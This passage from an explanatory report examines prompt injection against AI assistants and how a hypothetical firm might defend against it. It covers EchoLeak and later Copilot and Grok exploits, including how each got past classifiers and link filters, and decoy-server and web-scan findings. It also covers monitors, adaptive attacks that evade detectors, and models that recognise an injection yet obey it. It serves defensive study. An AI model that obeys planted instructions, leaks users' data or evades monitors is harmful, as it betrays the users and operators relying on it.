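In an early assessment, *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the attacks in AgentDojo, a standard set of simulated office tasks, with comparable task performance. Those tasks suit a fixed plan, because most need only a few predictable steps.

CaMeL lowers completion rates more on harder tasks. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues found that it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The separate data channel lowered it by another 3.2 points on average. Most failures came from committing to a plan too early. A CaMeL agent can take only the steps its planner foresaw, so it can't add a step when it finds something unexpected, as an ordinary agent can.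 Some agents also received data for the wrong dates or the wrong machine and carried on because the plan didn't include a check.

These figures don't account for harmless tasks that rules about labels would block, because the tests ran without such rules. Nikolaou and colleagues turned the rules on and tested CaMeL with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 97 AgentDojo tasks that contained no attack. CaMeL completed 49. It blocked at least 17 as rule violations, and in 22 others the plan did not do what the user had asked. The experiment compared CaMeL only with a modified version of itself, so it doesn't show how many of the tasks Haiku would have completed without CaMeL.

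Agents that operate a screen are the hardest case. A planner that cannot see the screen has to prepare for every window that might appear, and Foerster and colleagues' plans averaged about 41 tool calls, compared with five for AgentDojo. Their agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models that look at the screen after each step. Labels also help less here, because a click at a given point on the screen has no fixed meaning that a rule could check.

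Stronger planners should reduce these losses, and the gap between 21.6 and 13.4 points suggests that they already do. Checking plans earlier also saves effort. CaMeL finds a forbidden action only when the program reaches it, perhaps after hours of work. CaMeLoT, which Nikolaou and colleagues built on top of CaMeL, checks the whole program before it starts. If the program would break a rule, CaMeLoT sends it back to the planner with an example of how. It can enforce rules about order, such as requiring approval before anyone disconnects a computer from the network. It caught all seven deliberately unsafe plans, while a simplified CaMeL caught one. However, the researchers had chosen rules that CaMeL could not express. Rules that depend on facts known only when the program runs, such as who can currently open a shared file, still need CaMeL's later check.

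### Asking a person

Human approval needs no special planner, and it can cover actions that no one wrote a rule for. Its guarantees depend on exactly what the person approves.

Dongol compares two versions of an assistant that needs Alice's permission to send a reply. In one, her approval unlocks the sending tool for a single use. A planted instruction can make the model use that permission first to send her private data, and the software then refuses her real reply because the permission has been used. In the other, she approves the exact message, and the software will send nothing else. Every approved reply then goes out, provided that the model doesn't keep following planted instructions forever. An observer might still learn a little from when the messages arrive.

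The proof assumes that Alice reads what she approves. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people approve unsafe actions, and that even a careful reader can miss data hidden in invisible characters. Reviewing an action is harder still when approval is by voice. Meta also mentions users who confirm a warning without reading it.

Requiring approval takes up staff attention more than it reduces the number of tasks finished. If each of Calder's 600 staff approved ten actions a day and spent ten seconds on each, the firm would use nearly 17 working hours a day on approvals. Maya can reasonably check one letter to Brandt, but she would soon stop reading the requests if the assistant also asked about every calendar entry. Calder should therefore save approval for actions that are hard to undo or that send something outside the firm.

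### Tasks that need all three abilities

Firms may reply that the most useful assistants need all three abilities at once. McKerchar writes in *Inside the lethal trifecta*, published by the security company Sophos, that many assistants already have them. Meta concedes that its rule does not fit some uses that people want, such as an agent that works in the background, where stopping for approval would defeat the purpose.

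The reply is stronger for a whole platform than for a single request. To answer Maya's question about leaving the Brandt contract, the assistant must read an outsider's email and Calder's private files. The answer goes only to her, so the software can block the assistant from sending anything out, including through links and images. When she later asks it to give notice, it needs to send a letter, but she can name the recipient herself and approve the exact text. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that an email assistant's choice of actions should depend on untrusted text, so they expect a sufficiently flexible plan to reduce usefulness only slightly for most requests.

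A harder problem arises when the untrusted text contains the steps to follow. A customs office might email Calder a list of forms to complete, in an order that depends on the cargo. The assistant can't plan the work without reading the email, and the planner is then no longer separated from untrusted text. Foerster and colleagues regard this as a fundamental limit of the approach. Calder can have a person supervise such work or accept the risk.

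Better models make the choice less obvious, because they resist more attacks unaided and also lose fewer tasks to a fixed plan. A firm that uses GPT-5.5 might give up roughly 13 tasks in 100 to stop attacks that never succeeded in the tests above. That is probably not worth it for an assistant that summarises trade newsletters. If an assistant can change a supplier's bank details, though, a single successful attack could cost more than all the unfinished tasks, and the attacker can keep trying new wording until one works. David C advises that a language model may be the wrong tool for systems that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

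## Prompt injection outside the laboratory: disclosed flaws, web scans and decoy servers

In January 2025 Aim Labs, the research team of the security firm Aim, told Microsoft that an outsider could steal a company's data from Microsoft 365 Copilot by sending one email to an employee. The team had built a working attack, which it named EchoLeak. More than 10,000 businesses already used Copilot, so the flaw mattered far more than a failure in a simulated office.

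### EchoLeak

Copilot searches the user's mailbox along with files, SharePoint sites and Teams chats. The mailbox includes messages from strangers, so an attacker's email can end up in the prompt beside a confidential contract. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how Aim Labs made this likely by writing one long email with sections on many subjects that staff ask about, such as leave and onboarding. Each section could match a different question, and all of them contained the same instructions. Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, although Aim Labs didn't know how Copilot's search worked internally.

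The attack then had to get past Microsoft's safeguards.

| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Block messages containing instructions for the model | The email read like a request to the employee and never mentioned AI |
| Link removal | Delete links to outside sites from Copilot's answers | It missed another valid way of writing a link |
| List of approved sites | Stop the browser loading images from anywhere else | The list included a Teams service that would fetch other addresses on request |
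| Citations | Show the user which documents an answer drew on | The email asked its reader not to refer to it |

The attack put the data in the web address of an image, which the browser tried to load as soon as Copilot's answer appeared. That request went to the Teams service, which passed it on to the attacker's server. Aim Labs had first found a route through SharePoint, but it worked only if the employee accepted an invitation to an unfamiliar site. With the Teams route, the employee only had to ask Copilot a question and would have seen at most a broken image.

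The attacker could get whatever Copilot had gathered for that conversation, including earlier messages and retrieved files. Willison, whose "lethal trifecta" describes this combination of abilities, saw less novelty in EchoLeak than Aim Labs did, calling it an extended variant of leaks already seen in a dozen products. Many of those leaks required the user to click a link, but EchoLeak did not.

Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install, and it published an advisory on 11 June. TechRepublic's *First Known Zero-Click AI Exploit* reports a severity score of 9.3 out of 10. Aim Labs knew of no administrator setting that would have prevented the attack before the fix. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, report that Microsoft began removing embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming outside content, which closes one route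 for leaking data. Microsoft also reportedly added options to keep outside messages away from Copilot in some situations. These options keep out the untrusted text, but Copilot's answers then ignore messages such as a supplier's emails.

Microsoft told Aim Labs that the flaw had affected no customers, and Aim Labs knew of none either. Reddy and Gujral describe EchoLeak as the first real-world exploit of its kind. It targeted a real product, but their timeline records no use by criminals, and the only known attackers were researchers. Microsoft's assurance is more reliable than a customer's would be because Microsoft runs the servers that carried the requests, though it still depends on what those servers recorded. Aim sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger, but Microsoft confirmed the flaw.

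### The Copilot and Grok findings of 2026

Copilot remained vulnerable after EchoLeak's routes were closed. In June 2026 the security firm Varonis disclosed SearchLeak, which combined prompt injection with two conventional web flaws. According to TechRadar's *Microsoft 365 Copilot can be turned into a one-click data theft tool*, one click could expose data from the user's inbox, OneDrive and SharePoint. Microsoft fixed the flaw that month and rated its severity 10 out of 10.

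Varonis's next finding, CoSnitch, became public on 18 August. A specially made link could start a prompt in Copilot without the user's consent and send out personal data. Varonis found the weakness by questioning Copilot itself, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data via AI Prompt Injection* (2026). A United Nations University notice adds that a web page could also plant instructions in Copilot's memory, the notes it keeps about a user between conversations. The instructions survived password changes and a move to another device, so they would have remained even if someone at Calder had followed every step for cleaning up after an infostealer.

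Accounts disagree about which version of Copilot CoSnitch affected. UNU limits it to the consumer version, while the OECD's entry, labelled "AI generated", also names the enterprise one. Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) describes an attack that week on enterprise Copilot that leaked a password from the user's inbox. UNU's notice is more specific about versions and treats SearchLeak as a separate, related issue, so some of the confusion may come from merging the two. Employers had reason to care even if UNU is right, because staff also use consumer assistants for work.

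The Grok attack began when a user asked xAI's assistant to summarise a web page. The security firm Adversa had put encrypted instructions on the page along with the means to decrypt them, so safety filters scanning it would see only scrambled text. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* explains that Grok decrypted the instructions with its own code tool, treated the result as trusted, and sent the user's data, including past chats, to an address the attacker controlled. SC Media's *New attack bypasses AI guardrails by encrypting malicious prompts* (2026) reports that the method also got round safety rules in Google's Gemini. EchoLeak's email had got past Microsoft's classifier in a related way, since in both cases the model acted on the meaning of text that the filter had judged by its appearance.

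Microsoft took about four months to fix EchoLeak and eight to fix CoSnitch, which Varonis had reported in December 2025. Adversa told xAI about the Grok flaw in June 2026, and the attack still worked on 20 August, when Ars Technica published its article. During those months, customers couldn't know that their assistant had a flaw the vendor already knew about. The list of flaws is a poor guide to which assistant is safest, because researchers choose which products to examine and a product nobody has tested will have no disclosed flaws.

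### What people plant on web pages

Researchers attacked these assistants to find their weaknesses. In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026) searched 1.2 billion web addresses for prompt injections planted by other people. The addresses made up about half of the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive of the web.

The researchers collected phrases typical of injected text from earlier research and published attacks, then swapped in other verbs and nouns to make 3,963 phrases. Running a detection model on every page would have cost too much, so they used an algorithm that searches for all the phrases in a single pass. It found 27,860 matches, many of them in tutorials and news articles about prompt injection, which quote the same wording. The researchers grouped similar matches, inspected pages in a browser and kept only text that worked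 as an instruction to a machine. That left 12,075 injections, or 43% of the matches, on 9,676 pages.

About one page in 124,000 contained injected text of this kind. The pages belonged to 285 of 24.8 million hosts, which are roughly separate websites. The researchers then searched for more examples with Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines, bringing the total to 15,387 injections on 2,042 hosts. The extra examples help show what people plant, but they can't be used to estimate how common injections are, because the researchers searched for the phrases directly.

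| Purpose of the injected text | Injections | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Make the model fail or produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Forbid reuse of personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Make an AI visitor reveal itself | 3,096 | 245 |
| Override the model's instructions, aim unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promote a product, source or person | 1,521 | 139 |
| Obtain data | 13 | 10 |

Some injections had more than one purpose, so the rows add up to more than the total. Website owners themselves wrote roughly 81% of the Common Crawl examples. Most seem to have been annoyed by programs that copy their pages, and the most common text is an instruction for such a program to return random numbers. The people who wrote the injections also copied one another or reused their own text, since 54 templates account for 95% of the injections.

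Only 13 of the 15,387 injections were attempts to obtain data, and nine of those sought the assistant's system prompt. Another 157, counted in the first row, were attempts to make the model run commands, some of which would delete a database. A company is more likely to encounter promotional injections. If Maya asked her assistant to compare warehouse firms, a page might contain an instruction to recommend one of them, and she would have no reason to suspect the advice. Another 48 injections promoted job applicants.

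About 87% of the injections were invisible to a person reading the page. Many were in parts of the page's code that browsers never display, and others used tiny type or matched the colour of the background. Of the affected pages that the Internet Archive had saved a year earlier, two thirds already contained injected text, so most of these weren't brief experiments.

The researchers also tested whether the injections worked by asking 13 models to summarise pages containing 100 different injections, giving each page in four formats. The models followed the injected instruction in 81 of 5,200 runs, or 1.6%. Commercial models from companies such as OpenAI did so in five of 800. Small models had the highest rate, 8%, when they received a page as plain text. Many tools strip a page to plain text before passing it to a model, which removes the clues that somebody had hidden part of it.

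A low rate did not always mean that a model had resisted the injection. When the models received a page's full code, about a fifth of the runs failed, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six cases a model pointed out the injection and obeyed it anyway. The test covered only summaries, and none of the models could search a mailbox or send anything.

A phrase search finds the crudest attacks most easily. Aim Labs wrote its email to look like ordinary office instructions, and Adversa encrypted its commands, so such a search would probably have missed both. Khodayari and colleagues also warn that they would miss other languages, text inside images and sites that show the injected text only to AI visitors. Their figure is therefore a minimum for the public web, and it doesn't cover emails and shared documents, where an attacker after one company's data would be more likely to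 put an instruction. It may also be out of date, because a Google analysis they cite found 32% more malicious injections in February 2026 than in November 2025.

### What attackers try on decoy servers

For 90 days, the cloud security company Wiz ran decoy servers that imitated popular AI software, including LiteLLM and several programs for building agents, and recorded what intruders did. It published the results in August 2026 as *Inside 90 days of attacks on AI infrastructure*.

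Much of what it recorded was conventional hacking. LiteLLM can connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol, and a flaw in its login check accepted any token, even a single character. Another flaw was in the feature for testing new connections, which ran whatever command the user entered. Attackers used it to install a cryptocurrency-mining program, and the fake connection then reported success. Other researchers have linked the ransomware group Qilin to attacks that combine this second flaw with one in a different program.

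Prompt injection was the second pattern. Attackers sent prompts to agents that could run commands and told them to contact a server the attackers controlled. The contact proved that the agent had obeyed, even if its reply revealed nothing. Wiz calls this blind prompt injection. Once an agent had made contact, the attackers had it download further commands from a public text-sharing site, and successful sessions ended with another cryptocurrency miner.

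Wiz recorded which programs the decoys started and which servers they contacted. It did not capture the prompts, so it inferred their likely wording from published attack guides. The records are strong evidence that commands ran but weaker evidence that a model issued them, since a conventional flaw in the same software could leave some of the same traces.

The third pattern was that intruders' actions once inside showed they knew the software. On LiteLLM, they read the administrator's key from the running program's memory because it wasn't in a file. They asked the model to identify itself, which would help them decide whether access was worth stealing. One intruder hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder named like the one Claude Code uses for its settings.

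Wiz describes injection as one of three attack patterns but gives no number of attacks, so the share that used injection is unknown. It doesn't identify most of the attackers, though their actions suggest that they wanted computing power and model keys. The injections it reports were direct, meaning the attackers sent their text straight to agents that anyone on the internet could reach. A decoy has no employees who ask about suppliers or get email from colleagues, so it could not have recorded an attack like EchoLeak.

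Techzine's *First large-scale LLMjacking generates tens of thousands of attacks* reports that decoys in a similar study by Pillar Security recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, an average of 972 a day. One operation searched for open AI services, tested them and resold access at 40% to 60% below the normal price. Attempts began within hours of a decoy appearing in Censys or Shodan. Most of the weaknesses Techzine lists are missing logins, and it gives no separate figure for prompt injection. The daily average overstates the number of attackers, because one scanning program can open thousands of sessions.

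### AI services open to the internet

Attackers have many real servers to choose from. *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the company Mysterium VPN found 36,769 exposed AI endpoints (addresses where software accepts requests). Only 2%, about 735, had an HTTP authentication gate, which requires visitors to log in before the server answers any request. Some of the others may ask for a key inside the program itself, and some may be intentionally public chatbots, so 98% is too high an estimate of the share a stranger could misuse.

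The total also depends on which addresses the searchers checked and how they recognised AI software. The Hacker News' *We Scanned 1 Million Exposed AI Services* (2026) reports that Intruder, another security firm, used public logs of website encryption certificates to find about 2 million hosts with 1 million exposed services, far more than Mysterium VPN's count. Among them Intruder identified more than 90 open systems for managing agents, in fields including government and finance, where a stranger could have changed the agents' instructions or answers. Intruder also found that many AI projects leave login off by default.

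A login also fails to protect a gateway that accepts a well-known example key. Wiz tried the example administrator key "sk-1234" on 3,074 internet-accessible LiteLLM gateways, and 294 accepted it, according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). In Wiz's tests, that access exposed the owner's keys for model providers. A survey that checked only whether gateways required a login would have counted those 294 as protected.

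Researchers at Cybernews found 98 working installations of OpenWebUI, a web page for using language models, that had no login. TechRadar's *Multiple OpenWebUI AI servers infected with cryptominers and infostealers* reports that intruders had already compromised 45 of them, and that the infected servers were mining cryptocurrency and stealing credentials. The intruders did not need to trick a model. The sample is small and covers one program, but 46% is a high rate.

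Calder's first job is therefore to find any AI servers that its developers set up for a trial and left running, and to change their default keys. This takes little work compared with redesigning an assistant, and it stops the attacks that decoy servers record most clearly. It would not have stopped EchoLeak, which reached its target through an employee's ordinary login.

### Whether injection has led to a confirmed theft

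These findings can't be combined into a rate of successful theft. One email exploiting EchoLeak could have taken data from a company, but only researchers are known to have sent one. The web scan counts planted text, whether or not any company's assistant read it. Decoys record what attackers try against a server anyone can reach, which may be quite different from what they would try against Calder's mailboxes.

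None of this work identifies an organisation that lost data because its assistant followed instructions planted in a document, email or web page. In September 2025, Reddy and Gujral described earlier prompt injection attacks as largely theoretical, with no confirmed breaches. The Copilot and Grok findings of 2026 also came from demonstrations, which weren't designed to look for such thefts and so can't show that none had happened by December 2026.

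METR's loss in March 2026 comes closer, because an agent gave the attacker its model key on request. METR confirmed the incident, which fits a broad definition of direct prompt injection. But the attacker had already got in through the broken login page, and an intruder who could instruct the agent might have got the key another way.

A theft by planted text could easily go unreported. In EchoLeak, the employee would have seen a broken image at most, and the answer would not have cited the email responsible. The company's login records would have shown an employee using Copilot as usual. To detect such a theft, Calder would have to log the web addresses in its assistant's answers as well as the passages the assistant retrieves, and someone would have to notice a bank account number in an image address.

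## Monitoring for prompt injection: what controlled tests show

An injection monitor is software that examines what a model reads or does and flags suspected prompt injection. A company can't easily tell from its own traffic how good its monitor is, so the best evidence comes from controlled tests, which count how many planted injections a monitor catches and how many harmless messages it flags.

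### A monitoring pipeline

Suppose Calder adds a monitor to the assistant that Maya asked about the Brandt contract. For every request, the monitor should keep these records:

| Record | What it can reveal |
|---|---|
| The raw prompt, before any clean-up | Invisible characters, or text that imitates the end of a document |
| Each retrieved passage, with its author, source and date of last change | A file that someone altered shortly before the assistant read it |
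| Each tool call and its arguments | A step that the user's request did not need |
| Outgoing addresses, including links and images in answers | Data leaving for an unfamiliar site |
| The account and session | One account behind many flagged requests |

Zhang and colleagues suggest several ways to use such records. Software can compare the raw text with a normalised copy, since a large difference suggests hidden characters. It can also look for a document that keeps appearing in answers to unrelated questions. EchoLeak's long email, with sections on many office subjects, would have fitted that pattern. Tool results should be checked too, since a whole sentence is suspicious in a field that should hold only yes or no.

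The monitor can check a text before the model reads it. If it flags the email from Brandt's account manager, the software leaves the email out of the prompt, so the model never receives the planted instruction. At this stage, though, the monitor can only predict what the model would have done with the text. If it has access to the model's internal calculations, it can also check those while the model works. Or it can hold the model's request to use a tool and check the action before it runs. By then the model may have followed the attacker's instruction, but nothing has left the firm yet.

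After an alert, the software should stop the suspicious step and tell the user. If Maya's assistant tries to email an unknown address, the software can hold the message and show her the address. Doubtful cases can go to a slower, more expensive detector first. Someone in Calder's security team then decides whether each alert is real and, if it is, removes the planted text and searches the log for other answers that used it.

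### How each kind of detector decides

**Phrase rules** look for wording that attackers often use. Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, built a detector that adds up points. A text gets 3.6 points for telling the model to ignore all previous instructions, 2.8 for asking for the output in base64, an encoding that can disguise text, and another 2.0 for doing both, for a total of 8.4. The detector subtracts points when a text seems to discuss prompt injection for teaching or research. A reviewer can see which rules matched, but the rules miss any wording that nobody thought to list.

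**Trained text classifiers** learn from examples that people have labelled harmless or malicious. The classifier scores each new text, and the monitor raises an alarm when the score exceeds the alert threshold, which the firm chooses. *PVDetector* (2026) describes a classifier trained on English examples, which may be a weakness for a haulage firm that also gets email in German or Polish.

Sekar, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-Shot Embedding Drift Detection*, compare meanings instead. Their software turns a text and a clean version of it into embeddings, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and flags the text if the two lists are far apart. On 51,603 pairs of emails, it classified between 91% and 96% correctly, depending on which of four models produced the embeddings. It wrongly flagged 2.9% of clean texts on average, and 5.5% with the worst model. The method is of limited use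 to Calder, which has no clean copy of an email that a stranger has just sent.

**A second model** can apply written rules. *AgentWatcher* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2026) does this in two steps. When an agent is about to act, a small model finds the passages that most influenced the proposed action, about 630 tokens in all. Another small model reads those passages along with the user's task, the proposed action and a list of rules. It decides whether the passages contain a prompt injection, gives a reason and copies out the suspect instruction so that a human reviewer doesn't have to search for it.

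On AgentDojo's office tasks, the AgentWatcher monitor cut the success rate of fixed attacks from 22% to 1% or less. The agent completed 71% of its tasks, compared with 73% without the monitor. On AgentDyn's harder tasks, no attack succeeded, but the agent completed only 48.3% of them.

One of AgentWatcher's errors shows why prompt injections are difficult to identify. A user had asked an agent to buy a pencil set, and the mailbox contained a message from Alice asking for a new light bulb, with her account name and password so that the agent could pay. AgentWatcher flagged the message as an injection. It was harmless, but a person who didn't know Alice might have made the same mistake.

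Under another rule, AgentWatcher accepts instructions from a source that the user named. If Maya asks what Brandt's email says, AgentWatcher would accept an instruction in that email, even if an attacker had taken over the account manager's mailbox. Calder could remove the rule, but it would then get more false alarms when suppliers send genuine instructions.

**Signals inside the model** may reveal an attack before the model answers. In *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, Gupta and Tembey (2026), of the security company Operant AI, compared five detection methods on two open-weight models. They gave each model 2,000 prompts with injections and 1,000 without. They scored each method by the probability that it ranks a random attack above a random harmless prompt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

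Attention Tracker measures how far the model's attention moves away from the user's instruction. On the Qwen model, it scored 0.95 for attacks that worked but only 0.69 for those that failed. PIShield, which learned to separate clean prompts from injected ones, scored 0.64 for successful attacks and 0.90 for failed ones. The pattern was the same on Gemma, the second model. An alert from Attention Tracker is therefore better evidence that an attack is working, while an alert from PIShield is better evidence that one was attempted.

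A model may recognise an attack and still go along with it. Gupta and Tembey cite an experiment on 634 occasions when a probe had correctly detected that a small model had read an injection. In 47% of them, the model stated the risk in its reasoning and then took a step that did nothing to defend against it. Calder can't use any of these methods because outside companies run its models, but a provider could, as could a firm that hosts an open-weight model itself.

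**Checks on actions** compare the agent's proposed actions with the user's request, so they don't need to recognise the planted text. Progent limits the agent to the tool calls that the request justifies. CaMeL's labels, which enforce limits outside the model, are a similar check. These checks need a clear request to compare against.

### Different winners on different data

Akinrele and Gowda trained their detectors on only 694 prompts and tested them on three collections not used in training. One mixes harmful requests with ordinary ones, so it measures detection of jailbreaks more than of injections. Another pairs injections with harmless texts that contain suspicious words such as "ignore". The largest is a standard set of injections and harmless prompts. The table gives the share of attacks each detector caught when it wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless texts.

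| Detector | Harmful requests | Injections and lookalikes | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies only | 11% | 23% | 4% |
| DeBERTa classifier | 34% | 35% | 10% |
| RoBERTa classifier | 44% | 11% | 10% |
| RoBERTa with phrase rules | 46% | 28% | 12% |

DeBERTa and RoBERTa are small language models that the researchers trained to classify text. On prompts similar to its training data, DeBERTa caught 74% of attacks at the same false-alarm rate. A firm that tests a detector on such prompts will therefore overestimate how well it works.

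The best choice also depends on the alert threshold. On the collection with lookalikes, DeBERTa caught 35% of injections and a detector based on simple word frequencies caught 23%. If Calder could accept false alarms on 10% of harmless texts, the word-frequency detector would do better, catching 75% of injections compared with DeBERTa's 64%. LLM Guard, a ready-made tool that uses a classifier from the company Protect AI, also had uneven results. With false alarms on 5% of harmless texts, it caught 33% of the standard injections, more than any of the researchers' own detectors, but only 0.3% of those in the lookalike collection.

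Some of these differences depend on very few texts. The lookalike collection has 339 harmless examples, so a 1% false-alarm rate means about three of them, and one oddly worded example could change the ranking. The standard set has 1,993 harmless examples, so its column is the most reliable, and it also has the lowest catch rates.

These were collections of separate prompts, whereas an office assistant reads long emails and files in which the planted line may be a tiny part. Damianakis and Psounis add that the usual test sets for agents cover only some injection techniques. They examined entries to a competition in attacking an email assistant and found that competitors preferred techniques that the test sets include too rarely.

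### Why most alerts can be false

A detector that makes few mistakes can still produce mostly false alarms, because almost all messages are harmless. Suppose Calder's assistant reads 1,000,000 messages and 100 of them contain an injection. The detector catches 90% of injections and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It raises 90 true alerts and 9,999 false ones, so fewer than 1% of its alerts are real.

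In general, let p be the share of messages with an injection, c the share of those that the detector catches, and f the share of harmless messages that it flags. The share of alerts that are real is then pc / (pc + (1 − p)f). When injections are rare, f matters far more than c. Here p is 1 in 10,000 and c is 90%:

| Harmless messages wrongly flagged | False alarms | True alerts | Share of alerts that are real |
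|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9,999 | 90 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 90 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90 | 47% |

If the assistant read 50 texts a day for each of Calder's 600 staff, it would read a million in about 33 working days. At the 1% rate, Calder would get 300 false alarms a day, which would take ten hours to review at two minutes each. At 0.01%, it would get about three false alarms and three real ones a day, which one person could handle in a morning.

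The example's assumptions favor the detector. On the standard injections, the best of Akinrele and Gowda's own detectors caught 12% at a 1% false-positive rate, which would make about one alert in 800 real. The example may also assume too many injections, although the rate in company email is unknown. Khodayari and colleagues found injected text on one in 124,000 public web pages, and at that frequency even the detector with a 0.01% false-positive rate would be right in only about 7% of its alerts.

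A claimed false-alarm rate of 0.01% is hard to verify. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, a tester needs about 30,000 harmless texts with no false alarms, many times more than the collections above contain. Calder could get that many from one ordinary day of its own traffic by running the detector without blocking anything and having someone read whatever it flags.

Running a fast classifier before a slower detector reduces the total computing time. AgentWatcher takes 8.2 seconds per check on one powerful graphics processor, so a million checks would take 95 days. If a fast classifier ran first and passed on only the 10,000 or so items it flagged, AgentWatcher would need about 23 hours. An independent second check with a 1% error rate would also cut the 9,999 false alarms to about 100. Real detectors aren't independent, since they often flag the same harmless emails, and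 the second check can't recover an injection that the first one missed.

### When attackers adapt to the defence

Many published results come from fixed attacks, which testers wrote before they knew which defence they would face. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) instead adapted their attacks to each of 12 defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for most of them.

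The detectors did little better than the other defences. Attacks got past Protect AI's classifier, Meta's Prompt Guard and Google's Model Armor more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard, another classifier, 71% of the time. These attackers had the advantage of seeing the detector's score after each try. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people, with less information about the defences, still produced hundreds of successful attacks. Nasr and colleagues conclude that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks and are useful as one part of a defence.

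*AutoDojo* (2026) gives the attacker less to work with. Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) tested ten defences on five models with an automated attacker that learned only whether each attack had worked and improved it over six rounds. These are the success rates against agents that ran on GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model:

| Defence | How it works | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
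| PIGuard | Classifier | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | 7.2% | 15.4% |
| DataFilter | Model that removes injected text | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| DRIFT | Limits on actions, plus a model that judges text | 2.6% | 6.4% |

Without any defence, the adaptive attack succeeded 52.4% of the time. PIGuard's perfect score against the fixed attack was therefore weak evidence of how it would perform against an attacker who kept trying. The choice of model can also make a test misleading. Claude Haiku 4.5 followed the fixed attack in only 0.3% of cases with no defence, so any defence would have looked excellent on it.

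Attackers also got past PIGuard more often when the user's request was less specific. They succeeded 17.3% of the time when users named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when users told the agent to do whatever a document said, such as completing a to-do list on a web page. A malicious instruction looks normal in a to-do list, which makes it hard for a filter to detect. Three defences that limit actions, Progent, DRIFT and ROPE, kept attackers' success rate at 11% or less for every type of request.

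Progent also held up in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026), where an attack designed to get round it succeeded 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for the standard attack. The experiment used one attack template and three runs, so it is weak evidence that no attack could do better. In Ma and colleagues' test, the rate against Progent on GPT-4o-mini was 7.7%. AgentWatcher's developers also tried adaptive attacks on their own monitor, though they had less reason to try hard than independent attackers would. These attacks succeeded in 3% to 9% of cases on a single set of programming tasks, compared with 21% to 60% without the monitor.

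Detectors can also stop agents from completing legitimate tasks, and studies disagree about how often. Ma and colleagues found that PIGuard and Protect AI's classifier cut the number of completed tasks by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed text that the agent needed. Wang and colleagues also ran PIGuard on AgentDojo with GPT-4o-mini, and found a loss of two percentage points. In their test, PIGuard let through 6% to 8% of fixed attacks, compared with none in Ma and colleagues' test. This suggests that the two teams set it up differently, perhaps by using different thresholds or handling flagged text differently. A firm would need to measure the loss on its own tasks before relying on either figure.

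### How well frontier models resist

When a monitor misses an injection, the model itself is the last defense. Its resistance depends on how many attempts the attacker gets, so a success rate means little without that number. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) defines a measure for this, the share of test cases in which at least one of N attempts succeeds.

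Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, used this kind of measure at Google DeepMind. They built 100 scenarios in which an agent working for a user receives planted text in a tool's reply. Teams of AI attackers searched for text that would make that agent call an unrelated tool, with up to 320 attempts per scenario. The table shows how often the strongest attacker, Gemini 4 Argon, succeeded.

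| Target model | Within 150 attempts | Within 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13% | 34% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 66% | 90% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 69% | 94% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 97% | 99% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 99% |
| GLM-5.3 | 99% | 99% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 Flash | 99% | 99% |

Attack success depended heavily on the strength of the attacking model. Weaker models got through to Gemini 4 Argon in at most about 3% of scenarios within 150 attempts, compared with 13% when Argon attacked itself. As criminals gain access to better models, success rates measured today will understate the risk.

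Kurakin and colleagues, citing Google's October 2026 safety report on Gemini 4 Argon, write that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude follow fewer than 1% of the attacks taken from the Gray Swan Arena, a large public competition. This much lower rate comes from replaying those attacks without adjusting them to the newer models, so it measures how well a model resists known attacks. The higher rates come from tests against a patient attacker who sees the result of each try.

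Calder's risk per malicious email is probably well below 34%, partly because the researchers switched off the defences that Google normally runs around its models. The planted requests were also harmless, such as recording a blood pressure reading, and a model that followed one might still refuse to send out bank details. A stranger who emails Maya also seldom learns how her assistant reacted, so they can't refine an attack as Kurakin and colleagues' agents did. The gap between models still matters. Three of the seven are open-weight models with high scores for general ability, yet attacks succeeded against each of them in at least 95% of scenarios within 150 attempts.

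### What an imperfect monitor can do

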